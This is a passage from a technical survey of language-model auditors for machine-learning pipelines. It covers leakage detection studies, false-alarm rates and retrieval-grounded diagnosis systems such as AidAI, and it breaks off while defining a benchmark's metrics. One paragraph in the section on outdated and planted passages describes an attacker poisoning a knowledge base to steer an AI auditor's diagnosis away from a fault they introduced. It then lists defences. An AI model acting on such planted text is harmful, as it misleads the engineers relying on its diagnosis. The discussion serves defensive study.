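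Some leaks can't be detected from the code alone. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, give the example of a set of brain scans that includes twins and siblings. Splitting people at random is correct when they are unrelated, but here it can put one twin in the training set and the other in the test set. Because their brains are similar, the model then learns about test subjects from their relatives. The code for the split is the same in both cases, so an auditor needs the data, or a description of it, to tell whether there is a leak.

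### Facts from the running program

*CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a model to see facts about a running program as well as its code. The programs were notebooks, which are divided into cells that the user runs one at a time, with the results kept in memory. The test set contained 111 machine-learning notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science website, each with one crash, and a corrected version of each. The model had to predict whether the next cell would crash and explain why. In one condition it saw only the code that had already run and the new cell. In the other it also received a summary of the relevant objects in memory, such as the dimensions of a table or the number of classes in a dataset.

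The false-positive rates in this table follow from the published precision and recall. Each entry shows the result without the summary, then with it.

| Model | Crashes predicted | Crashes predicted and correctly explained | Sound notebooks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% → 89% | 62% → 73% | 46% → 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 64% → 67% | 50% → 56% | 24% → 11% |
| GPT-5 | 71% → 79% | 57% → 71% | 19% → 18% |

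The summary improved explanations more than predictions. GPT-5 correctly explained 80% of the crashes it predicted without the summary and 90% of those it predicted with it. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the gain in just predicting crashes could have been due to chance, but the gain in both predicting and correctly explaining them was statistically significant for all three models.

In one notebook, GPT-5 failed to predict a crash from the code alone. The notebook trained a model on a table with 58 input columns and then applied it to a table with 53. Both tables came from outside files, so the code didn't include their sizes. When given the two column counts, GPT-5 predicted the crash.

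The rates for silent faults could be quite different from those for crashes. But many silent faults also depend on facts that exist only while the program runs, such as whether the same patient appears in two tables, so a short summary of those facts would probably help with silent faults too.

### Longer inputs and missed faults

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) asked 22 models to list the mismatches between a research paper and its code. Most of the papers were about machine learning. The test set contained 92 real mismatches, taken from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers. In one, the code mapped two quantities into the range from 0 to 1, but the paper's formula did not.

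The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches between paper and code. Giving the models only the code lowered recall by 19 percentage points on average. Recall also fell steadily as the combined length of paper and code grew. Length may not be the cause, because longer codebases may contain subtler mismatches, but the drop is a reason to give an auditor a summary of the relevant objects, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of everything the pipeline has produced.

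To measure precision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked the additional mismatches that three models reported in 20 papers. These and the known mismatches made a pool of 129.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 56% | 70% |

The true recall is probably lower, because the pool includes only mismatches that someone found. These auditors missed a lot but were usually right when they reported something, whereas the auditor in the AI-scientist experiment raised many false alarms. The form of the question may explain part of the difference, since an auditor asked to list problems can leave out doubtful ones, while one asked about leakage must answer yes or no for every project.

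The hardest mismatches to find were steps in the code that the paper doesn't mention. An auditor can look for each step the paper describes, but has to decide which of the code's many undocumented details matter. The same difficulty should arise with a company's pipeline, especially a poorly documented one.

According to *PRISM* (2026), an evaluation of automated peer reviewers, human reviews caught only 31% of the critical flaws in research papers, while the most thorough automated reviewer caught 64%. At least 3.6% of the flaws the automated reviewer reported were invalid.

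### Faults in published scientific code

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that divides the work between large and small models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 66 detection patterns in advance. Each pattern contains a question about one fault, references to the relevant software library's documentation, and at least six test files, half with the fault and half without. A small model with 8 billion parameters then answers all 66 questions about a user's file in one to two and a half minutes on a single graphics card.

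The small model uses the pattern for scaling averages to look for averages computed before the data is split. The pattern also lists exceptions that don't count as faults, such as averages loaded from a configuration file. Without such exceptions, the small model would flag a lot of sound code.

The tool was 97.7% accurate on the test files written for its patterns, but did much worse on real code. On files from 38 published papers that applied machine learning to science, 62% of its findings were valid, but Samsonau had used those files to improve the patterns. On a second set, sampled after the patterns were final, 54% were valid.

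The tool was least reliable about the faults it rates critical, which include data leakage. Only 5 of its 21 critical findings (24%) were valid, compared with 68% of the findings it rated high and 72% of those it rated medium.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped build and check the patterns and also judged which findings were valid. If it is wrong about a fault, the same error could affect both the pattern and the verdict. Recall on the published code is unknown, because nobody has counted the faults in it.

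A separate test used Kaggle notebooks in which people had labelled the leaks, so it gives both figures.

| Kind of leakage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing the data before splitting it | 100% | 65% |
| Using the same test data repeatedly | 18% | 80% |
| Overlap between training and test data | 0% | none found |

Preprocessing before the split is often visible in the order of two lines of code. Finding the other two kinds of leakage may require following the data through the whole file, which a small model probably does poorly. Conventional programs can trace data this way. Samsonau acknowledges that these programs are currently more precise for the kinds of leakage they cover, and cites one with 93% precision.

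Improving precision also meant missing some real faults. Over three rounds of revision on the first set of papers, invalid findings fell from 408 to 45, but valid findings also fell, from 116 to 85.

### Errors spread across many rows

Auditors that can run code on the data have had a different weakness. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) planted three systematic errors in each of three public datasets and gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Python session to find and repair them. Each time a model submitted a cleaned training set, they told it how well a classifier trained on that set performed on clean test data.

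The models could detect values that made no sense within a single row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, flagged implausibly high fish consumption in landlocked countries such as Nepal. It then multiplied the figures by an arbitrary 0.3, which didn't really repair the error.

No model noticed that every hotel booking from 2016 had 10 days added to its lead time, the interval between booking and arrival. Each altered row looks normal on its own, so the error is visible only by comparing 2016 with other years. The models seldom made such comparisons. They typically printed the first few rows and some summary statistics, checked for impossible values, and then began submitting attempts.

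The hotel data was hard for people too. Two data scientists had an hour with each dataset and made no improvement on that one. The models generally did better with hints about where the errors were, but a vague hint sometimes led a model to "correct" a column in a way that made the classifier worse. The study measured the classifier's performance, so it gives no recall or false-positive rate for detecting errors.

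These models are now old, but the weakness had not disappeared by November 2026. That month, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reported that a newer auditor flagged 46% of faulty tables and 3% of clean ones, but missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled target column. Both faults can ruin a machine-learning pipeline, and a short program can find exact duplicates.

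### A current model and its false alarms

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They also made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. In some copies the predicted risk was too low for a particular group of patients, in others a known risk factor had the opposite effect, and in the rest the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

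GPT-6 Astra could not see the data or the training code. It could only write programs that sent data on invented patients to a model and received predictions. It audited each of the 32 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

It also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on the sound models, although the prompt allowed an empty list. The average list for a sound model had 17 entries. Across all the models, 60% of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check failed a test they had set in advance.

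Most of the failures were exaggerations, usually of real jumps in risk that were below the threshold. The predictions of models built from decision trees rise in steps by design, and GPT-6 Astra reported many of those steps as problems. But 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

The planted flaw came first in the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. The order was little help on the sound models, where the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 runs Liu and Yang could not find it in the model. A user who doesn't know whether a model is flawed therefore has to check even the first problem listed.

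Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. Since the prompt named the same three kinds, the experiment does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a fault that nobody anticipated. The experiment tested finished models instead of pipelines. An auditor could use the same method to find that a model underestimates the risk for some group, but would need other artifacts to learn which step of the pipeline caused the problem.

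How often a reported fault is real can depend heavily on its subject, as with scicode-lint's critical findings. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) examined the objections that automated reviewers raised to machine-learning papers without planted errors. For the leading systems, a panel judged 67% of the objections about mathematics clearly false, compared with 3% of the general ones. For most of the systems, the panel judged fewer than one objection in ten clearly false overall. Many of the rest were presumably fair, so work that researchers use as a "clean" comparison can have real faults. If correct objections to that work are counted as false positives, the measured false-positive rate will be too high.

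### What a flag is worth

Precision falls as faults become rarer. Suppose a company audits 1,000 pipelines, of which 100 leak, and the auditor performs at the rates Luo and colleagues measured for leakage when it was given code and logs. It flags 83 of the 100 leaking pipelines and 22% of the 900 sound ones, which is 198. Only 83 of the 281 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

Now suppose that half of the pipelines leak.

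| | 100 of 1,000 leak | 500 of 1,000 leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking pipelines flagged | 83 | 415 |
| Sound pipelines flagged | 198 | 110 |
| Flags that are right | 30% | 79% |
| Leaking pipelines missed | 17 | 85 |
| Unflagged pipelines that leak | 2% | 18% |

The auditor is the same in both columns. By Bayes' rule, its flag multiplies the odds of leakage by 83/22, or about 3.8, so the odds after a flag depend on the odds before it. If the auditor had only the paper, the factor would be 47/56, which is less than 1, so a flag would lower the odds of leakage.

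Routine scanning of pipelines that seem to work is usually closer to the first column, where most flags are false. A flag there justifies a quick check, such as searching for rows that appear in both the training and test data, but not stopping a project. Scanning can still be worthwhile, because the team examines about 3.4 flagged pipelines for each leak it finds, compared with 10 if it chose pipelines at random. For half of the flags to be right, an auditor with the same recall would need a false-positive rate of about 9%.

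An investigation of a known failure is closer to the second column. If a model had excellent test scores and then did badly after launch, leakage is already a likely cause, and a flag is probably right. The greater danger is that the auditor misses a leak. Almost one in five of the unflagged pipelines leaks, so the lack of a flag doesn't rule out leakage.

Some fields may resemble the second column even without a known failure. Samsonau cites a review of brain-imaging studies that found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of them.

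A flag is not very informative when the auditor nearly always reports something. If 10% of models were flawed and an engineer treated any problem listed by GPT-6 Astra as a flag, only about 11% of the flagged models would have a flaw, so the engineer would know hardly more than before the audit.

Precision also depends on who decides what counts as a fault. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculated what share of the short functions rejected by language models would be correct. The share would be 35% if 10% of all the functions reviewed were faulty, and 12% if 30% were. These figures use the researchers' own rulings on disputed programs. Without those rulings, they are 59% and 27%.

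A team can often choose how strict its auditor should be about accepting a suspected fault as real. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) compared models at telling real silent bugs from false alarms in the software libraries that pipelines run on. GPT-4.1 mini was lenient, with 90% recall and 66% precision, while DeepSeek R1 was strict, with 48% recall and 77% precision. These percentages fit a sample of only 21 real bugs, in which case the lenient model found nine more of them but raised seven more false alarms. The lenient model would be the better choice when a pipeline has already produced a failed model and someone is looking for the reason. In a nightly scan of hundreds of mostly sound pipelines, its extra false alarms would soon outnumber the extra faults it found.

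## Retrieval from a curated knowledge base

Retrieval grounding gives a language model information that its training text doesn't contain, such as local facts and past incidents. Before the model answers, a program searches a knowledge base (a maintained collection of documents) and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. Engineers often call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

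### Four steps, each with its own errors

Suppose a model's predictions got worse after Monday's retraining, and the company keeps reports of past failures.

First, a program splits the reports into passages and indexes them. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists. A badly placed split can separate a symptom from its cause. If a report describes bad predictions on its first page and the faulty code on its third, a search for the symptom may return only the first page.

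The auditor then turns the symptom into a search query. A vague query finds little, but a query that covers too much can also fail. *AidAI* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that diagnoses failed jobs on Microsoft's GPU clusters. In one case, a report of an uncorrectable memory error also contained two other kinds of error. The system included all three in its summary, and the search found none of the earlier memory errors in the database.

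Next, the program converts the query into numbers too and compares it with every passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|),

where q and p are the lists for the query and the passage. It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and lower the more they differ. The program returns the few passages with the highest scores. Some passage always has the highest score, so unless the program sets a minimum, the model will receive passages even if none is relevant.

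Finally, the model writes a diagnosis from the symptom and the retrieved passages. It may overlook the right passage, rely on an irrelevant one, or claim more than a passage supports. If the auditor saves its query and the passages it received, an engineer can tell whether a wrong diagnosis came from the search or from how the model interpreted the passages.

### What a knowledge base can contain

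| Content | Example | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| General best practice | Keep all scans of a patient on one side of the split | Rarely |
| Facts about the local system | In the age column, −1 means "unknown" | Whenever the system changes |
| Records of past incidents | Accuracy fell in May because a join duplicated rows | When someone replaces the part that failed |

In a case from Microsoft, GPT-4o diagnosed a customer's failed job without a relevant local fact. The job had failed with a warning that it could not open a device called mlx5_1. GPT-4o judged hardware failure the most likely cause and suggested confirming it with ibv_devinfo, a standard diagnostic tool.

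In this setup, each virtual machine has eight fast InfiniBand cards for data and one Ethernet card for control traffic. Microsoft's engineers knew that mlx5_1 was the Ethernet card. The customer had mistakenly included it in the variable that tells the training software which cards to use for data. The fix was to correct that setting rather than replace any hardware.

The suggested test, ibv_devinfo, would have failed even on sound hardware, because security restrictions prevent it from working inside the containers on these machines. A customer who ran it might well have taken the failure as confirmation. General best practice could not have prevented the mistake, because mlx5_1 may be an ordinary data card on another company's machines.

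### How AidAI searches its records

Microsoft's incident records are well suited to a knowledge base because many of the faults recur. Yang and colleagues analysed about 1,300 incidents from the year to March 2024. More than half involved GPUs, and each distinct GPU fault occurred 8.8 times on average.

AidAI prepares three resources in advance:

- **An incident database.** It contains the description and root-cause label of each past incident, indexed for similarity search.
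- **A taxonomy of causes.** This is a tree with three levels, such as system software, then CUDA (the software that programs use to run on NVIDIA's GPUs), then a version mismatch. A language model proposed the labels from old incidents and merged duplicates. Troubleshooting guides supplied more labels, and the design calls for human experts to review the result. Labels come with scripts that test for the fault.
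- **Local facts.** These cover internal tools and system configuration.

For a new incident, AidAI first retrieves the two most similar past incidents and treats their causes as hypotheses. It runs the scripts for each hypothesis, and a separate agent uses the results to confirm or reject it. If the agent rejects both, AidAI ranks the branches of the taxonomy, drops those it considers irrelevant, and follows the most likely one down to a specific cause. If the scripts don't support that cause, it backs up and tries another.

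If the taxonomy also fails, AidAI consults its local facts, proposes further causes and suggests tests for the customer to run. The last resort is a support ticket that lists the hypotheses already tested.

Yang and colleagues randomly set aside 208 of the 778 usable incidents for evaluation and built the database and taxonomy from the rest. They scored the diagnoses with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AidAI reached 0.854 when every incident counted equally (micro F1) and 0.816 when every category of fault counted equally (macro F1).

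Yang and colleagues also evaluated a one-shot system that retrieves similar incidents and asks GPT-4o to choose a cause without testing it. It was right in 48.1% of cases. OpenAI's o1-preview was right in 62.0% from the incident description alone, so retrieval did not guarantee an advantage over a stronger model without it. They adapted the one-shot system from RCACopilot, which Microsoft uses for its email services, but left out the stage that collects diagnostic information, so 48.1% may understate what the original design could do.

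AidAI's similarity search of past incidents, with scripts to reject bad matches, resolved 51.4% of the test cases. Adding the taxonomy raised this to 84.0%, and the final stage raised it to 86.3%. The scripts contributed to all three figures, but when GPT-4o received the results of every script at once, without the guided search, its macro F1 was only 0.427.

Selecting the test incidents at random probably made the task easier, because the database could contain incidents that happened after the one being diagnosed, including repeats of the same fault a few days later. A system in use at a company could retrieve only earlier incidents.

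AidAI's incidents come from machine-learning work, so they are more relevant here than failures of ordinary cloud services. But most concern hardware or system software, and many come with an error message. Faults in users' applications recurred only 1.9 times on average, and faults in machine-learning frameworks 1.1 times. If the faults in a company's data and training code are similarly varied, its records will contain an exact precedent less often.

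### Why similar descriptions can have different causes

A mismatch between the CUDA driver versions in one Microsoft customer's container and on the virtual machine caused a problem that looked like failing hardware. The customer reported the error "invalid device ordinal", the machine's log contained an error from the GPU's system processor, and rebooting helped only until the customer resumed work. A search for similar cases could easily have returned reports of real hardware failures.

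Reports describe where a fault became visible. Different faults can make a program fail at the same place with the same message, and the detail that separates them may be a setting the customer didn't think to mention. Incidents with the same cause can also be described differently. Yang and colleagues found that ten incidents with the same cause had, on average, between 4.8 and 7.6 clearly different descriptions, depending on the cause.

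Machine-learning pipelines probably have this problem even more, because many different faults can cause a symptom like "accuracy fell after retraining". A single similar record can't settle the cause when several fit the symptom, but a set of past incidents can show which cause is more common in the company. It can also suggest which tests distinguished between the causes last time.

The records are also biased. AidAI did much worse on incidents caused by users. Its data came from the platform where people report infrastructure problems, so even reports of users' mistakes contained error messages from infrastructure tools, and AidAI tended to attribute those incidents to the infrastructure.

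### What past failures added at SAP

In *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management*, Bui, Grintz and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of knowledge helped GPT-4o deal with failures in the delivery pipeline that automatically builds, tests and releases SAP HANA, a database system. The pipeline had failed 76 times in six months, from 18 causes. For each failure, the researchers interviewed the engineers who had fixed it, asking what caused it, how they resolved it and which log lines pointed to it.

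The model received three kinds of knowledge, in every combination. "Facts" describe the pipeline's structure and names. "Instructions" give the steps an experienced engineer would take, along with solutions to common failures. "Records" are the three past failures of the same job whose logs were most similar to the new one. An indirect solution fixes the problem but includes unnecessary work.

| Knowledge given | Exact solution | Indirect solution | Incorrect solution |
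|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 | 50 |
| Facts | 15 | 21 | 40 |
| Instructions | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Records | 70 | 4 | 2 |
| Facts and instructions | 33 | 33 | 10 |
| Facts and records | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| Instructions and records | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| All three | 69 | 5 | 2 |

Records helped by far the most, raising exact solutions from 17% to 92%. But Bui and colleagues built the records from the same 76 failures, and they describe no step that hides a failure's own record from the model. The prompt also told the model to follow matching records exactly. The 92% therefore mainly shows that GPT-4o can find and copy a known solution. It is weak evidence of how much records of past failures would help with new ones.

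The model did slightly worse with all three kinds of knowledge than with records and either one of the others. It produced one fewer exact solution and two more incorrect ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding facts to instructions reduced exact solutions from 40 to 33, which is a clearer sign that more text can hurt. Most of the inexact answers still solved the problem, but with unnecessary steps.

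Local knowledge was more useful for finding the step where a failure began, which an auditor has to do before proposing solutions. That step may lie several pipelines down the chain. A language model found it in 64 of 76 cases without local knowledge and in 74 with it. In ten of the twelve misses without local knowledge, the model had reached the right step but guessed that there was another one below it. A list of the pipeline's real names and log formats makes the model less likely to invent a step.

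Even with a matching record, the model sometimes added steps before the recorded solution, and some of those steps were wrong. Bui and colleagues now plan to have an ordinary program look for a matching failure first and apply the old solution. The program would call the language model only if it finds no match or the rebuild fails. A machine-learning team could do the same for jobs that stop with a familiar error, but silent faults may leave no log line to match.

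### Which records, and in what form

A collection of resolved problems can still be hard to use if each record is a long discussion. Guan, Xu and Rogers (2026), in *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis*, compared several ways of storing such records, using the public bug tracker of Dataverse, software for research-data repositories. A small language model reduced each resolved report to a symptom, a root cause and a resolution.

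GPT-5.2 then diagnosed 1,172 of the bugs under four conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on several questions, and the table shows the average scores.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Right cause | Right fix | Claims traceable to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 0.238 | 0.184 | 0.429 |
| Pieces of past discussions | 0.325 | 0.187 | 0.865 |
| Past bugs organised by the official documentation | 0.526 | 0.373 | 0.684 |
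| Records of symptom, cause and resolution | 0.931 | 0.809 | 0.965 |

In the second row, where the model was given pieces of old discussions, most of its claims came from the retrieved text, but its diagnoses were usually wrong. Guan and colleagues call this "retrieved but wrong". A piece may describe a symptom without its cause, or a cause without its remedy, and the model then connects pieces that don't belong together. A citation checker that only confirmed that each claim appears in a source would have passed many of these diagnoses.

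Documentation has a different weakness. It describes how a system should work, which may not help when the system fails. In one of the paper's examples, Dataverse silently stops issuing permanent identifiers for datasets after a configuration change. The documentation explains how identifiers work, but not why this setting disables them. The documentation of a machine-learning pipeline probably has similar gaps.

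Unlike the SAP experiment, this one removed each bug's own record before the diagnosis, but some overlap may have remained. The best-matching record had an average similarity of 0.88 to the new report, which is very high for two different bugs. The tracker may contain many duplicates, and a few bugs produced more than one record. The comparison of formats is also imperfect, since the index of discussions had 1,147 pieces and the index of structured records had 1,457 entries, so the first may have covered less of the history. The advantage of structured records is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but a team shouldn't expect 0.931 on its own pipeline.

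### Turning thousands of descriptions into a list of causes

People also describe the same cause in many ways, so it is hard to count how often each cause occurs. At Amazon, 2,196 support tickets about incorrect shipment quantities contained 5,076 different wordings of causes, 92% of which appeared only once. *Diagnostic Knowledge Graphs*, by Chen, Zhang and Shen, groups 97% of the wordings under 73 standard causes.

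A language model first extracted the chain of causes from each ticket. A clustering program then grouped similar wordings, and a language model merged groups that described the same cause and called for the same action. This put "Barcode unscanned at intake" in the same group as an entry about an unreadable barcode, although the two share almost no words. A domain expert checked 50 of the assignments and judged 46 correct.

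For each symptom, the method also arranges the causes in a tree and records how often each one occurred. The agent then chooses from known causes instead of inventing its own wording. The table shows, for three problems, how often the best of the agent's three suggestions was the right action.

| Problem | Ticket only | With 20 similar tickets | With the tree | With the tree and prepared database queries |
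|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment stuck in receiving | 41% | 43% | 66% | 73% |
| Incorrect quantity | 11% | 26% | 49% | 55% |
| Shipment stuck in transit | 32% | 41% | 37% | 38% |

Twenty similar tickets helped the agent much less than the tree did on the first two problems. The tree covers causes that a search may miss, and its frequencies are the local base rates that Bayes' rule requires. For shipments stuck in transit, no method was clearly better than the others. The causes there were more evenly spread, so knowing their frequencies helped the agent little. The further gain from the database queries was too small to distinguish from chance.

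Logistics complaints have little in common with machine-learning faults, but people describe both in inconsistent terms. Engineers may call the same fault "leakage", "contamination" or "overlap between train and test". A standard list of faults would let a team count them and score an auditor by exact comparison, instead of using the unreliable similarity scores found in many root-cause tests.

### Faults with no precedent

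A list of known causes helps less when the actual cause is missing from it. Yang and colleagues simulated this by deleting labels from AidAI's taxonomy and repeating the diagnoses. Accuracy fell from 100% to 93.8% on illegal memory access, from 100% to 75% on corruption of a GPU's stored information, and from 42.5% to zero on version mismatches between the CUDA software on the host and on the virtual machine.

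Illegal memory access usually produces a recognisable error message, so a language model may identify it from general knowledge, whereas a version mismatch depends on how several parts fit together. The deletion may also have been incomplete, because Yang and colleagues describe removing labels from the taxonomy but do not mention removing them from the incident database. A completely new fault could therefore be harder to identify than these figures suggest.

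An auditor with a fixed list of known faults may mistake a new fault for the most similar one on the list. An engineer then applies the fix for the old fault and perhaps closes the incident. The list therefore needs a "none of these" option, and someone has to follow up when the auditor chooses it.

To avoid duplicates when adding causes, Chen and colleagues compare new causes with the existing tree and consider only those that don't match it and have been seen at least twice. A language model then decides whether each is new or a rewording, and the method adds at most three per symptom in each round. Requiring two sightings prevents clutter, but it also means the tree can't help with a fault the first time it occurs.

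### When the passages don't contain the answer

Retrieval can make a model less likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of the paper's questions without retrieved documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 19%. Many of the additional answers were right, but the models also often gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient, meaning that no plausible answer to the question followed from them.

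Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit and harm of search separately in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half of their 1,188 questions had no answer, for example because they rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Search raised nine models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, eight of the nine models declined to answer less often with search. The rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5% for one small model, Hermes3-3B, and by an average of about 2.5 percentage points for the other eight.

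The models did worst on questions that left out information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. They recognised only 28% of these without search and 22% with it. Many diagnoses resemble such questions, because the artifacts leave out a fact that would decide between two causes. Xie and colleagues also found that models declined to answer more often when the search results included evidence that the question had no answer. A knowledge base could provide similar evidence by recording investigations that found no cause or found that the alarm was false.

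A clear instruction also reduces unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked two models three-part questions about subjects such as immigration rules, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the missing parts, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to use only the material and to say when it didn't cover something cut the rates to zero and 6%. When a stronger model scored the same answers, the rates were 2% and 9%.

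This was a small pilot with 30 cases, but any auditor can adopt the instruction with almost no effort. As a side effect, Llama also withheld 7% of the answers that the material did contain. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved text, also found both errors. Many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient, and some, particularly smaller ones, declined questions that the evidence did answer.

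The instruction was less effective against exaggeration. Mohammadi's material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, and a model answered that the required score is 6.5. The stronger model judged that about 17% of Claude's answers and 19% of Llama's on the covered parts still contained a claim that the material didn't support. Similarly, if a record calls a driver mismatch "a common cause" of some error, an auditor could report that the mismatch caused it this time. The cited record would be real and mention the right error, but it wouldn't support the diagnosis.

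Passages that are correct but too general can also lead models to guess. *CLADE* (2026) tested models on biomedical questions with passages that named only the family to which the answer belonged, and the models still guessed a specific answer. A best-practice guide is too general in the same way if it says that leakage inflates test scores when the engineer needs to know which column leaked.

### Outdated and planted passages

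Telling a model to abstain when evidence is missing offers little protection against wrong evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with different sets of passages. When the answer was missing and the prompt told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage had the correct name or number replaced with a wrong one, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the error.

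Prompting the models to reason about the passages first made little difference. Comparing each answer with the model's answer from memory reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. This comparison would be even less suitable for a company's knowledge base, because retrieval there is meant to supply facts that the model lacks, and a correct local fact may contradict the model's general knowledge, as it did with mlx5_1.

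The test was demanding, because a fluent passage may give no sign that it is wrong, and a person who had only the passage might accept it too. But outdated documents pose the same problem. A note that was true before a supplier changed its feed remains clear and relevant afterwards, and ranks just as high in a search. SAP's delivery pipeline changed often enough that its log format changed several times, so notes on how to read those logs would also have gone out of date.

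Someone who can add text to the knowledge base can deliberately exploit the same weakness by planting documents that steer a diagnosis, for example away from a fault they introduced. Setiawan cites an experiment in which a few planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. Obvious precautions are to control who can write to the knowledge base, record the source of every entry, and review changes before the auditor uses them. The model can't be the only safeguard, since it may have no way to tell a planted fact from a genuine one.

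### Upkeep, and what DeepFix's knowledge base contains

Curating a knowledge base mostly means keeping its entries accurate. Each local fact needs a date and an owner who checks it when the system changes, and each incident record needs a confirmed cause. The Dataverse system adds every resolved incident to its index, and its benchmark uses causes that developers discussed and confirmed. If an auditor added its own untested diagnoses instead, it could later retrieve an early mistake and repeat it.

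Some of this work gets easier with time. Microsoft's taxonomy needed fewer new labels as the year went on. But configurations can change at any moment, so a knowledge base with a stable list of causes may still lead to wrong advice about the current system.

Mamar Seydou and Sharma currently get the best practices in DeepFix's knowledge base from Sonar, a Perplexity AI model that searches the web and writes an answer from the pages it finds. They acknowledge that DeepFix depends on the quality of this material and that someone must keep curating and updating it. Developers can also add their own documents to the knowledge base.

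As published, DeepFix's knowledge base is only weakly curated. Perplexity's search selects the sources and a language model, Sonar, summarises them, but no person checks the result before DeepFix uses it. Sonar can misstate a page, and the reasoning agent can then misapply the summary. The advice can also differ between two audits of an unchanged pipeline, because the web has changed or Sonar has worded its answer differently. Since anyone can publish a web page, the precautions against planted documents are hard to apply.

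A larger limitation is that web search mainly supplies general best practice, not details of how a particular company labels its data or what went wrong there last year. In the food-waste case, a search would confirm that stratified sampling is a good remedy for mismatched labels, but it wouldn't reveal that the labels might be weights in grams. A one-line local note on what the label column contains would have been more useful.

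The timing of the search may also matter, because DeepFix's agent consults the knowledge base while it is forming hypotheses. If it searches for "bad train-test split" rather than for the symptom, most of the pages it finds will be about bad splits, and the hypothesis will seem better supported than it is. Searching for other possible causes of the same symptom would test the hypothesis more fairly.

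The planned test of DeepFix without its knowledge base would be more informative if it also included a version with local facts and confirmed records from the same company, and used faults that occurred after the last record.

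## Tying each hypothesis to evidence from the pipeline

General advice applies to sound and faulty pipelines alike, so it can suggest a root cause but can't show what went wrong in a particular run. Establishing a leak requires evidence from the run itself, such as a patient number that appears in both the training and test tables. Local facts also need evidence from the run. In the Microsoft case, knowing that mlx5_1 was an Ethernet card explained the failure only because that job's settings listed it among the cards for data.

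An auditor can also name the right root cause without inspecting any evidence from the pipeline. An engineer can't distinguish this unsupported correct answer from a wrong guess, because both are equally fluent and neither comes with anything to check. The clue that led to the right guess may also be absent next time.

### Scoring the answer and the evidence separately

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) measured how often this happens when language models diagnose data pipelines. Its benchmark, released in November 2026 ahead of a conference the next year, has 83 working data environments built from public databases, code repositories, recorded incidents and synthetic scenarios. In each one, a program maps how the tables, columns, queries, tests and logs depend on one another. For most tasks it then plants one of 21 kinds of fault, such as a wrong join or a renamed column, reruns the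 pipeline and records the downstream symptom. Because the program planted the fault, the root cause and the chain of objects leading to the symptom are known without anyone labelling the case by hand.

The model under test sees only the symptom. It can sample rows, run queries, read logs and incident reports, and trace dependencies, and it ends by naming one object as the root cause. The tools record every object it inspects. If V is the set of inspected objects and π is the set of objects on the accepted evidence path, the main measures are:

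RC@1 = 1 if the named object is the faulty one, and 0 otherwise

evidence recall = |V ∩ π| / |π|

conditional unsupported rate = P(evidence recall < 0.5 | RC@1 = 1)

Root-cause accuracy is the average of RC@1 over all cases. Evidence recall is the share of the path that the model inspected. The unsupported rate is the share of correct answers for which the model inspected less than half of the path. A model could reach full evidence recall by opening everything, so Kwok and colleagues also compute evidence precision, |V ∩ π| / |V|, which falls with every irrelevant object the model opens.

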